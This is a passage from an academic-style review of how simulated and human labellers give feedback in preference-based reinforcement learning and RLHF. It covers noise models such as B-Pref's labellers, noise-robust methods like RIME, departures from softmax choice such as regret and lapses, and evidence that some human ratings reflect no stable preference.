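Later accounts have tended to state these findings more strongly. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, summarise them as showing that both methods perform well only when the simulated expert makes no errors. Lee and colleagues had qualified that claim with "often". In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, PEBBLE succeeded at pressing a button 93% of the time when 10% of 10,000 answers were wrong. When 30% were wrong, it succeeded only 22% of the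 time, even with twice as many answers.

### Close calls and random flips

The Stoc and Mistake labellers both give wrong answers, but on different pairs. One way to compare them is by the average reward each gives up by its choice, which is the chance of picking the worse segment multiplied by the gap in reward between the two segments.

| Reward gap | Stoc: chance of error | Stoc: reward given up | Mistake: chance of error | Mistake: reward given up |
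|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.19 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.27 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.07 | 10% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.005% | less than 0.001 | 10% | 1.00 |

The average loss per answer with Stoc never exceeds about 0.28, however far apart the segments are, but with Mistake it grows in proportion to the gap between them. Stoc, the softmax labeller, may confuse two good walks. Mistake flips answers at random, so in one out of ten comparisons between a walking robot and a robot lying on its back, it will prefer the one on its back.

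*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction and adds that no reward function can explain the flipped labels. This is true for a learner that uses the Bradley-Terry model. Such a learner can fit Stoc's errors, which occur exactly as often as its formula predicts, but not Mistake's, because a labeller that is right 90% of the time on both close and clear pairs breaks the rule that odds multiply along a chain. The closest fit usually underestimates the large gaps.

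A softmax labeller is an easier test for a method because its errors fit the method's assumptions and serious errors are rare. A method that does well on this test may still fail with a labeller that makes fewer errors overall.

### Methods built to withstand wrong answers

Several researchers built methods to do better on the B-Pref benchmark. Cheng and colleagues chose the Mistake labeller because it had reduced performance the most. Their method, RIME, relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels. An answer is therefore suspect if the half-trained reward model assigns it a very low probability.

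RIME measures how surprising each answer is by its cross-entropy loss under the reward model. Suppose the largest loss among the answers it has already accepted is 0.1. The model then gives each of those choices at least a 90.5% chance. If it is equally confident about a new pair, a wrong answer will have a chance of at most 9.5%, or a loss of at least 2.35. RIME uses this loss as its cut-off, plus an allowance that shrinks as training goes on. It keeps answers below the cut-off and drops those above it, unless the model gave the recorded choice less than a 1 in 1,000 chance, in which case RIME reverses the answer and uses it. RIME also trains the reward model during the exploration phase, so that the model can help filter the first answers.

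Cheng and colleagues tested RIME at five error rates of up to 30%. Averaged over those rates, it pressed the button successfully 86% of the time, compared with 50% for PEBBLE, and it doubled PEBBLE's return on Quadruped. On Cheetah, a running task, the two did equally well. SURF, RUNE and MRN, three other methods designed to learn from fewer answers, averaged below PEBBLE on all six tasks. Methods that need fewer answers seem to depend more on each one, which tests with only an oracle would not have revealed.

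Having more answers also helped RIME. With 30% of answers wrong, it pressed the button 39% of the time after 10,000 answers and 80% after 20,000.

*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) raised the error rate to 40%. It trains three reward models at once. Each model selects the 60% of answers on which its loss is lowest and passes them to the next, so no model selects its own training data. The agent also gets one to three expert demonstrations. Success rates reached 90% on some robot-arm tasks. The scripted errors were still random flips, as in RIME.

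Cao and colleagues continue to use both Stoc and Mistake. Their method starts from a rough reward function available before training and uses comparisons only to learn a correction to it. For the button task, the rough reward might be the distance from the robot's hand to the button plus the distance the button still has to travel. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts at the end of training.

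| Method | Stoc | 10% flips | 15% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 71.8 | 16.0 | 2.3 |
| Correcting a distance-based reward | 98.5 | 98.8 | 46.0 |
| Correcting a reward written by GPT-5 | 94.9 | 91.3 | 48.7 |
| Correcting a reward learned from demonstrations | 86.6 | 46.5 | 28.8 |

The gain is large, but it comes from information that the labeller's mistakes don't affect, and it provides little evidence about how to interpret mistaken answers. The columns also differ in more than the labeller. The Stoc experiments built on PEBBLE and trained for 300,000 steps, while the flip experiments built on MRN and trained for 500,000. The baseline of 16% at 10% flips is far below the 93% that PEBBLE achieved on the same task with the same error rate in the RIME experiments. Results from the same simulated labeller are comparable only if the rest of the set-up is also the same.

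Both groups then tested their methods with a few people. Cheng and colleagues asked five students who knew nothing about robotics to train a one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted an expert's hand-written reward function, but RIME still learned consecutive backflips from 100 answers and beat PEBBLE. Cao and colleagues had five volunteers answer 400 questions about opening a window, and their method also beat PEBBLE, although the screen showed each segment's true reward as a guide for doubtful cases. A simulated labeller can be useful if it predicts which of two methods will do better with people, even if it doesn't predict how well either will do. These results suggest that simulated labellers can make that comparison, but two small trials, each on one task, are weak evidence.

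### Simulating more than comparisons

A known reward function can generate other kinds of feedback as easily as comparisons. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds in ten environments:

- ratings from 1 to 10, from sorting segments into bands by reward
- comparisons of two segments
- demonstrations by expert agents
- corrections, in which an expert replays a segment from the same starting point and does better
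- descriptions, which give the average reward for a cluster of similar situations and actions
- comparisons of two such clusters

An experiment like this would be very hard to run with people, because someone who is good at rating might be bad at demonstrating. The experimenter couldn't tell whether a result came from the kind of feedback or from the person's skill at giving it. In the simulation, all six kinds of feedback come from the same reward function.

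Comparisons had no special advantage. Descriptions and comparisons of clusters generally gave the best results, and descriptions also worked well despite noise. This may be partly because the experimenters defined a description so that it gives the learner an actual reward value, which no comparison does. They acknowledge that collecting such descriptions from people would be difficult.

Metz and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the rewards and derived the comparisons from the noisy values, whereas B-Pref's Mistake labeller flips answers. Their method is Thurstone's model of 1927, and it produces errors much like softmax ones, mostly on segments with similar rewards. Moderate noise sometimes improved the trained agent even though it made the reward model less accurate, especially with corrections. They suspect that the noise made the reward model less likely to put too much weight on close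 pairs, which would fit B-Pref's finding that ties can be more useful than an oracle's firm answers.

They also found that a learned reward function could correlate poorly with the true one and still train a good agent, as it did for a simulated humanoid, or correlate well and train a mediocre one. Only an experimenter who has the true reward function can discover this. They call the Gaussian noise a simple assumption and hope that later work will fit it to measurements of people.

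### Faults that are not on the list

Researchers may build methods that withstand only the faults that B-Pref simulates. RIME is a good test of this because it filters answers by how unlikely they are under its reward model. If the model scores a pair as equal, it gives either answer a 50% chance. A wrong answer then has a loss of 0.69, well under a cut-off of 2.35, so RIME keeps it. Softmax errors are largely of this kind, but Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with the Oracle, Mistake, Skip, Equal and Myopic labellers and not with Stoc, the softmax labeller.

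*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tests RIME on errors that depend on what the segments contain. The experimenters kept the number of wrong answers fixed and changed only which answers were wrong. The table gives RIME's average return, out of a possible 1,000, when 30% of the answers are wrong.

| Where the wrong answers fall | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
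|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs that the reward model scores as nearly equal | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Pairs of similar segments | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs that are similar and have nearly equal scores | 369 | 296 | 156 |
| Pairs with very different forces at the joints | 625 | 440 | 216 |

Every patterned kind of error in the table did more harm than random flips on Cheetah and Quadruped, but less or about the same on Walker. Single cells are unreliable because each condition had only five runs and their results varied widely. Overall, though, it is fairly clear that an error rate alone doesn't predict how much damage the errors will do. When 10% of answers were wrong, the patterned errors led to lower returns than random flips in 83% of cases across the three tasks.

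The ranking of methods changed too. Under random flips on Cheetah, RIME averaged 602 and RUNE 424. Under the patterned errors, RUNE, which has no filter, was the steadiest of the four methods tested. RIME was not consistently the best in 94% of cases on that task. This is a problem for the modest version of the case for simulation, because which method did better depended on which simulated labeller the experimenter used.

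Using random label flips to explain human data can also mislead. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* investigates why its method struggled with human labels for a simulated robot hand. Most of those labels contradicted the true reward. In a controlled test, the paper flips labels at random on Quadruped tasks, finds that all the methods get worse as the error rate nears 50%, and concludes that label quality was the main obstacle. But labels flipped at random 50% of the time contain no information, whereas labels that contradict the reward function 60% of the time still contain some.

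Lee and colleagues suggest combining several faults in one program, since no single labeller may match real behaviour. Researchers have since done so. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies short-sightedness, softmax sampling, flips, skips and ties to every question, for simulated users who each have their own reward function. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* adapts B-Pref's faults to users who mark single segments as good or bad. A combined labeller is a harder test, but it loses some of the benchmark's original advantage, because a method's failure can't easily be traced to one fault.

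Defenders of simulation can fairly reply that a simulation exposed RIME's weakness. The experimenters suspected that people confuse similar segments, wrote a labeller that does so, and found the problem without recruiting anyone. Researchers can add other faults to simulated labellers this way, but each one starts from a guess about people. Cheng and colleagues themselves call for noise models closer to real human errors, and *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* proposes user studies to find out how often non-experts make the mistakes it simulates.

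## The case that people depart from softmax in systematic ways

The faults built into B-Pref's simulated labellers were guesses about how people err. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, call the benchmark a promising step but object that it draws on neither the literature on cognitive biases nor human data. They also complain that most researchers working on learning from human feedback assume that people are noisy but unbiased. They think a realistic model has to be personal, contextual and dynamic. It should depend on who is answering, since a novice and an expert can judge different things reliably, and on the setting, since a doctor may check an AI system's output more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. It should also change over time as the person learns, tires or loses interest.

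Lindner and El-Assady support this view with argument and a list of 18 open research questions, and they report no experiment of their own. They also concede that researchers use simple models mainly because these make learning tractable. Some of what they ask for costs the softmax rule little. A tired labeller can have a lower β than a fresh one, and an expert a higher β than a novice, and all of them can still choose by softmax. The harder cases are departures that no value of β can reproduce. They break different parts of the formula

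P(i) = exp(βR_i) / Σ exp(βR_k)

where the sum runs over every option k in the set.

### Near-copies of an option

Suppose a commuter likes driving and taking the red bus equally well, and does each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. Softmax gives each of the three equally good options a probability of one third, so the predicted chance of driving falls from 50% to 33%. With nine bus colours, it would fall to 10%. A real commuter who doesn't care about colour would presumably keep driving half the time and split the other half between the buses.

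The error arises because the softmax denominator counts every bus as a separate option. In a random utility model, softmax requires independent noise for each option, but whatever makes the red bus attractive on a particular morning also makes the blue one attractive.

This problem doesn't arise when a labeller compares a single pair of clips, because there is no third option to take a share of the choices. If the two clips are near-copies, their rewards are nearly equal, and softmax's prediction of about 50% for each is reasonable. Similarity can still affect how easily the labeller tells the two apart, but a separate β for similar pairs can represent that.

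To interpret a demonstration, a learner compares it with every trajectory the person could have taken. Most trajectories have countless near-copies, since a robot arm, for example, can shift any path by a millimetre. The predicted probability of going left around an obstacle therefore depends on how many slightly different paths lie on each side.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose a remedy that divides each option's weight by its similarity to all the options, itself included:

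P(i) ∝ exp(R_i) / Σ s(i, k)

Here s(i, k) is largest when i and k have the same features, and falls along a bell curve as their features move apart. In the bus example, if s is 1 for identical features and 0 for very different ones, and colour is not one of the features, the car has a total similarity of 1 and each bus has 2. The weights are then 1, ½ and ½, so the car is chosen 50% of the time and each bus 25%.

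In an online test of this, 80 people chose a path across a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw one good path on the left of the obstacle and one on the right. The other group saw the same left path and three paths on the right that were similar to one another. In the first group, 47.5% chose the left path. Based on that figure, softmax predicts that 23% of the second group would choose it, and LESS predicts 47.5%. In the second group, 15 of 37 people (41%) chose it.

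Bobu and colleagues report that their result differs significantly from the softmax prediction but not from their own model's. But their test treats the 47.5% as exact, although it comes from only 40 people. Allowing for chance in both groups puts the result about 1.8 standard errors from the softmax prediction, which is suggestive but not decisive. Neither model predicted the mild preference for one of the three right-hand paths. LESS also has a practical weakness, because the modeller has to decide which features make two trajectories similar, and people may group them by something else.

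### Options that affect each other's value

Softmax gives each option a value that doesn't depend on the other options. Huber, Payne and Puto tested this with decoys in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982). Suppose a shop sells one phone that costs $500 and runs for 20 hours, and another that costs $300 and runs for 12. It then adds a third that costs $550 and runs for 18 hours. The third phone is "asymmetrically dominated" because it is worse than the first on both price and battery life, but worse than the second only on price. Adding a decoy like this can raise the share of people who choose the option that beats it, here the $500 phone.

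Under softmax, adding an option can only lower the chances of the existing ones, because it adds a positive term to the denominator and leaves their numerators unchanged. Every random utility model has this property, whatever the shape of its noise, as long as the new option doesn't change the utilities of the existing ones. LESS does worse than softmax here. It lowers the weight of the $500 phone because the decoy resembles it, even though adding the decoy makes people more likely to choose that phone.

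The decoy effect may matter less for preference learning than for shopping. It appears most reliably when numbers describe the options, and typically disappears when people taste a drink or see a hotel room in a photograph. Labellers mostly watch clips or read text, and usually see only two options at a time.

Intransitive choices, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, would affect pairs directly. Tversky (1969) reported in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that he could produce them predictably under the right conditions. One of his experiments used five gambles. The first offered 7 chances in 24 of winning $5.00, and each later gamble added one chance in 24 and took 25 cents off the prize, ending at 11 chances in 24 of winning $4.00. Some people chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, because the odds looked almost the same, but chose the better odds when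 comparing the first and last, where the difference was obvious. Softmax instead predicts that someone who usually prefers each gamble to the next will prefer the first to the last most strongly of all.

The evidence that people have intransitive preferences is disputed. According to Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because his analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true order of preference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsidered his data along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences was still lacking. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), nevertheless lists cycles as an established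 violation of the Bradley-Terry model, which is a firmer claim than this evidence supports.

Even if people's preferences are transitive on every occasion, their choices can still depart from softmax. For example, a person's ranking might change with mood and be equally often A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Over many occasions, this person would pick A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. From the first two rates, softmax predicts that they would pick A over C 80% of the time, but they would do so only a third of the time.

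### Lapses

Under softmax, mistakes disappear as the gap in reward grows. People also misclick, look away or misread the question, and they can do so on the easiest pair in the set. This is why Christiano and colleagues built a 10% rate of random answers into their learner. In general, for a lapse rate of λ,

P(A over B) = (1 − λ) × softmax + λ/2

so agreement with the true reward can't exceed 1 − λ/2, or 95% in their case, however large the gap.

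Lowering β can't reproduce the effect of lapses. A labeller with β = 1 who chooses at random 10% of the time is right 95% of the time at a gap of 10 and 71% of the time at a gap of 1. A plain softmax labeller needs a β of about 0.29 to make as many mistakes at a gap of 10, and would then be right only 57% of the time at a gap of 1. A learner that assumes plain softmax with β = 1 will infer a gap of about 2.9 from 95% agreement, whether the true gap is 10 or 100.

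Christiano and colleagues assumed the 10% rather than measuring it, and say only that early experiments had shown this and their other adjustments to be helpful. A natural way to measure lapses is to include questions with an obvious answer. The grid study by Bobu and colleagues included one, and 3 of the 80 participants failed it by choosing a longer path straight through the obstacle. Someone clicking at random would choose that path only about a quarter of the time, so the true rate of random clicking may have been nearer 14%, though three people are far too few to settle it.

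Experimenters commonly remove such people before analysing the data, as Bobu and colleagues did. This makes sense for studying preferences, but the cleaned data understate how often an ordinary pool of labellers gets easy questions wrong.

### Mistakes that a person repeats

A softmax simulation draws each choice independently. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work by one of three routes. Route B is the best, but the person takes route A four days in a row. Most people would predict route A for the fifth day. If the rewards are known, softmax still predicts route B, because the earlier choices don't affect its prediction.

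Suppose softmax gives route A a 10% chance on any one day. Four days in a row then have a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the person instead picked a route once, with the same 10% chance of picking A, and then stuck to it, the probability of the same four days is 10%. Laidlaw and Dragan model people in roughly this second way. They apply softmax to policies, meaning complete rules for how to act in every situation:

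P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

Before seeing any behaviour, the model assigns some probability to many policies and more to the better ones. Each observed action then raises the probability of the policies that would have produced it. Seeing someone walk around the right side of an obstacle once raises the predicted probability that they will go right next time, even if both sides are equally good.

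The policy model was tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens tested, ordinary softmax predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. Players often repeated the same inefficient move each time they reached the same situation, and softmax kept predicting a different one. The policy model predicted real players nearly as well as a network trained to imitate recorded human games, although its only human data came from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

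These results concern actions in a game whose reward was known, not answers to comparison questions, but the same distinction between random and systematic errors applies to labellers. If a softmax labeller picks the better of two clips 73% of the time, taking the majority of nine answers raises this to 93%. Repeating the question doesn't correct a mistake that comes from a habit, such as always judging a walk by its last few steps, because the labeller gives the same wrong answer each time.

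### Many people treated as one

The softmax formula has a single reward function, but most large datasets combine answers from many people, and a model fitted to them can make a divided pool look like one person with a mild preference. Suppose 60% of labellers favour answer A by a reward gap of 4 and the other 40% favour answer B by the same gap. With β = 1, the pool picks A about 60% of the time, the same rate as a single softmax chooser who favours A by a gap of about 0.4.

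Asking each person the same question twice would tell these cases apart. If everyone were nearly indifferent, with a gap of 0.4, people would repeat their answers about 52% of the time. In the divided pool, they would do so 96% of the time, provided that they weren't just remembering their first answer. Few datasets that collect one judgement per labeller per pair allow this check.

Recovering the full mix of opinions is harder. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that when annotators differ, pairwise choices can't identify the hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Simulating a divided population is fairly easy, since each simulated labeller can be given a separate reward function. Each may even be a perfect softmax chooser, but a single such chooser can't represent the whole population.

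### Judging decisions instead of adding up rewards

Under all the objections so far, the reward of a segment is still the sum of the rewards at each step. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) question this assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They compare two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car drives towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car is about to crash at the start but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because it ends before anything bad happens, but most people would probably say the second shows better driving.

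The usual model, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return model, puts the difference in summed reward, Σr_A − Σr_B, into the logistic formula. Their alternative uses regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable results, it is

regret = V(start) − [Σr + V(end)]

where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from that point on. The model then replaces the difference in summed reward with a difference in regret, in reverse order because less regret is better:

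P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(regret_B − regret_A)))

In the car example, suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −1. The first car starts safe, with a V of 0. It gets no penalty but ends where it can't avoid a crash, so V is then −100 and its regret is 0 − (0 − 100), or 100. The second car starts where a scrape is the best possible outcome, so V is −1. It takes the scrape and ends safe, so its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0), or 0. With β = 1, people choose the car that is about to crash 73% of the time under the partial return model and almost never under the regret model.

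When chance affects the results, Knox and colleagues measure regret at each step as the expected total reward of the best action minus that of the action taken. This measures the quality of the decision rather than the luck of the outcome. A winning lottery ticket produces a high summed reward, but buying it was still a bad decision if the odds were poor. They suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on how they are asked.

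The experimenters tested both models on choices made by workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The workers played a game in which a delivery van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface. Coins added $1 and roadblocks subtracted $1. Each participant learned these values, played practice rounds, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the experimenters had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

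Because the reward function was known, each model had only a single number to fit, the scale of the rewards, and was scored on how well it predicted held-out choices.

| Model | Average loss per choice | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the loss into a geometric mean. The regret model improves on a coin toss by about 70% more than the summed-reward model does, but both leave most of the variation in people's choices unexplained. A more direct test used only pairs of paths with the same difference in summed reward, either 1 or 2 points. Within these pairs, people tended to choose the path that improved the van's prospects more, with a correlation of at least 0.3, which would not be expected if they simply added up rewards.

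The regret model also makes a demanding assumption, that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues designed the game so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best route was hard to find, and regret still predicted choices better. That result may not hold for labellers who have no idea how a four-legged robot should walk. The difference between the models mostly disappears in ordinary language-model training, where a labeller compares two complete responses and nothing follows them.

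The oracle and nearly all of B-Pref's simulated labellers use summed rewards, so even the oracle would give an answer to the car example that most people would call wrong. Adding or removing noise doesn't fix this. Knox and colleagues also found that modelling preferences with regret led to better learned behaviour than using summed rewards, and proved that preferences based on regret reveal more about the reward function.

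### Keeping the formula and changing its inputs

The regret model is still softmax, with the same logistic curve and the same β, but applied to a different quantity. Several of the other remedies also keep softmax and change what it is applied to. LESS applies it to the reward minus the logarithm of an option's total similarity, and Laidlaw and Dragan's model applies it to policies. A defender of softmax can therefore accept much of the evidence and reply that earlier researchers applied a good formula to the wrong things.

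This reply works only if something restricts how the values are set. Otherwise, a modeller could set each option's value to the logarithm of how often people choose it from a given set. Softmax would then fit those choices perfectly, including any decoy effects, but predict nothing about the next set. Regret is well restricted because it is computed from the same reward function as the summed reward, plus the rules of the game, and the two models have the same number of adjustable parameters. LESS has looser restrictions because the modeller chooses the features.

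The reply does not work for lapses and pooled disagreement. Softmax with a single value for each option cannot produce an error rate that stops falling at 5%, or a crowd that is divided even though each member is certain. Modeling lapses requires a mixture of softmax and random clicking, and modeling pooled disagreement requires a mixture of several softmax choosers. Adding either mixture is a small change to a program that generates answers, but a larger change to a learner, which has to work out which part of the mixture produced each answer.

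### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Researchers can also try to reduce the mismatch by changing how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people turn a reward function into choices without changing the reward function. They used the delivery game again, taught everyone its rewards, and randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group steered towards either summed reward or regret.

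The first experiment, with about 40 people per group, displayed each path's summed reward or its regret on the screen, without telling participants to use it. This was a proof of concept, since nobody can display these numbers when the reward function is unknown. The second experiment, with ten people per group, taught participants to calculate one of the two quantities. They studied a worked example, practised on pairs with feedback, and then compared 50 new pairs without help. A variant gave the same lessons but tested people on a different game about a spaceship, with different rewards. The last experiment, with nine people per group, changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

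The table shows the percentage of choices that agreed with the target rule when it is applied without noise.

| Method | Summed reward: control | Summed reward: steered | Regret: control | Regret: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 48.6 | 75.3 | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Training | 53.7 | 75.5 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0 | 86.3 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Changing the question | 54.8 | 65.2 | 69.9 | 68.7 |

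Showing people the numbers and training them in the same game each had significant effects for both rules. The other two methods worked only for summed reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game wore people out, and those participants did report more trouble concentrating. Regret also had less room for improvement, because the control group already agreed with it 73% of the time.

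In all four control groups, where nobody had steered the participants, people agreed more often with regret than with summed reward, by between 7 and 15 percentage points. This supports the earlier finding with new participants, although the research teams overlap and the games are similar.

The wording of a question can also have unintended effects. In a further experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to judge where the van ended up as well as what it earned on the way. The question had no significant effect in that direction, but it moved people significantly towards regret, a measure of how good the decision was.

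The samples are small for such conclusions. Ten people answering 50 questions each produce 500 choices, but the significance tests treat those choices as independent, which they aren't. The experimenters also taught participants the reward function. In real preference learning, labellers have to apply a rule to their own unwritten goals. The spaceship game doesn't test that either, because its players also learned the rewards in advance.

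People can also follow a rule they don't always agree with. After the training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average rating was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for summed reward, although the two groups followed their rules equally often. Training can therefore bring people's answers closer to the learner's model but further from what they would have said on their own.

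## The case that some answers express no stable preference

In the departures from softmax described so far, the labeller may misclick, repeat a mistake or judge decisions instead of outcomes, but still has a reward function that a better choice model might recover. A more radical objection is that some answers reflect no fixed reward function, and that the labeller gives them only because somebody asked. If so, a more realistic model of human error won't help, because there is no right answer to recover.

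### Answers without opinions

The objection comes from survey research. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse used congressional votes to estimate the figure for members of Congress at 18 in 20.

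Some people must have changed their minds in two years, but respondents' party loyalty was far more stable over the same period, and their answers about school desegregation were more stable than those about foreign aid. The least stable answers were about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing, an issue that many people had probably never considered before the interview. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People without an opinion give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

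The figure of 13 in 20 fits two different accounts. If 30% of people have a firm opinion and the rest toss a coin, 65% will give the same answer twice. The same happens if everyone has a mild opinion and picks the favoured side 77% of the time, as a softmax chooser would with β = 1 and a reward gap of about 1.2. A third interview wouldn't help, because both accounts predict that 47.5% of people will give the same answer three times. For four matching answers, the first account predicts 39% and the second 36%. A few repeated answers therefore can't show whether a group of people has weak preferences or whether most of its members have none.

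### Answers that depend on the question

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found a different kind of instability. They asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets of roughly equal average value. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the risky bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

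The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but set a higher price on the risky one 88% of the time. Of these students, 127 (73%) priced the risky bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% of the students never made it. Students who reversed had rated their original preference just as strong as those who didn't, so indifference doesn't explain the pattern.

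A learner that fitted the softmax rule with β = 1 to the pooled choices would estimate that the two kinds of bet were about equally good. It would estimate from the prices that the risky bets were better by about 2. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by adjusting down from the amount they could win, whereas a choice has no such starting point. In a second experiment, of the two amounts at stake, only the possible loss affected choices and only the possible win affected prices.

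In a third experiment, with 14 students, careful instructions and real payouts reduced the reversals but did not eliminate them. One student interviewed by Lichtenstein and Slovic had chosen the safe bet all three times, but had priced it at 400 points each time and the risky bet at 500, 650 and 550. The student was satisfied with both sets of answers. Repeating either question would not have revealed a problem, because each has a stable answer. But the two answers conflict, and there is no more reason to call one the student's true preference than the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic also reported the effect among casino patrons in Las Vegas, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

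In 1995, Slovic concluded that people often don't carry a complete ranking of options in their heads. They construct a preference when asked for one, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time.

Answers about language models can also depend on the form of the question. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk with four models side by side, then rate each conversation from 0 to 100 and rank the four. The model a participant rated highest was also the one they ranked first 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% for random answers. Many of the mismatches may be near-ties, because the models' average ratings were all within about 10 points of each other. Participants' general wishes seemed steadier. When they reread what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although agreeing with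 one's own words is easier than making the same judgement twice.

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this research to preference learning for language models (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). They argue that researchers have put great effort into combining labellers' answers and very little into checking whether the answers are preferences at all. They distinguish four kinds:

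- non-attitudes, which reveal nothing about the labeller's values and which a learner should drop or count for less
- constructed preferences, which reveal something, but may hold only for one wording or setting
- measurement artefacts, which result from misreading the task or from a badly designed question
- genuine preferences, which stay much the same across occasions and wordings, although some are only half formed

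To test whether an answer expresses a stable preference, Ghafouri and colleagues propose asking the question again later, rewording it, swapping the order of the options, and comparing answers to related questions. Two answers on a 100-point slider might count as consistent if they are within 15 points of each other, but someone who moved the slider at random would pass that test about 28% of the time.

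None of these tests can detect when people understand the question differently. If one labeller takes "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting, each can answer consistently, and a learner will still wrongly attribute their disagreement to a difference in values.

### Evidence from two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries rated language models' replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100.

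When the same person rated two similar prompts, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs from PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 pairs from PluriHarms (36%). The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because the model's reply was the same in only 65 of the 136 pairs, and different replies to the same message can deserve different scores.

In 44 of those pairs, the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by hand:

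| Kind of answer | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection | 63 and 85 |

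The percentages don't show how common each kind of answer is, because the sample contains only inconsistent pairs and the sorting depended on whether the researchers could imagine a stable preference about the content. They couldn't imagine one about greetings, so they classified every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude. Boredom or a careless movement of the slider would produce the same scores. PRISM participants also rated up to four opening replies together, so someone might score a greeting low because a warmer one was next to it. That person could still choose consistently between the two greetings, and preference learning mostly relies on choices.

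For PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues examined seven pairs of similar requests and judged three of the pairs equivalent in substance. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of two equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0.

That reactor pair is not the best evidence, because the two versions also had different averages (80 and 65), which suggests that many people saw a real difference in harm. A pair about finding security flaws in an app is more convincing. Its averages were almost equal, at 48 and 49, but 22% of people rated the two versions more than 30 points apart. There were only three equivalent pairs, though, so the overall rate could easily be different for other requests.

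### What removing inconsistent annotators proves

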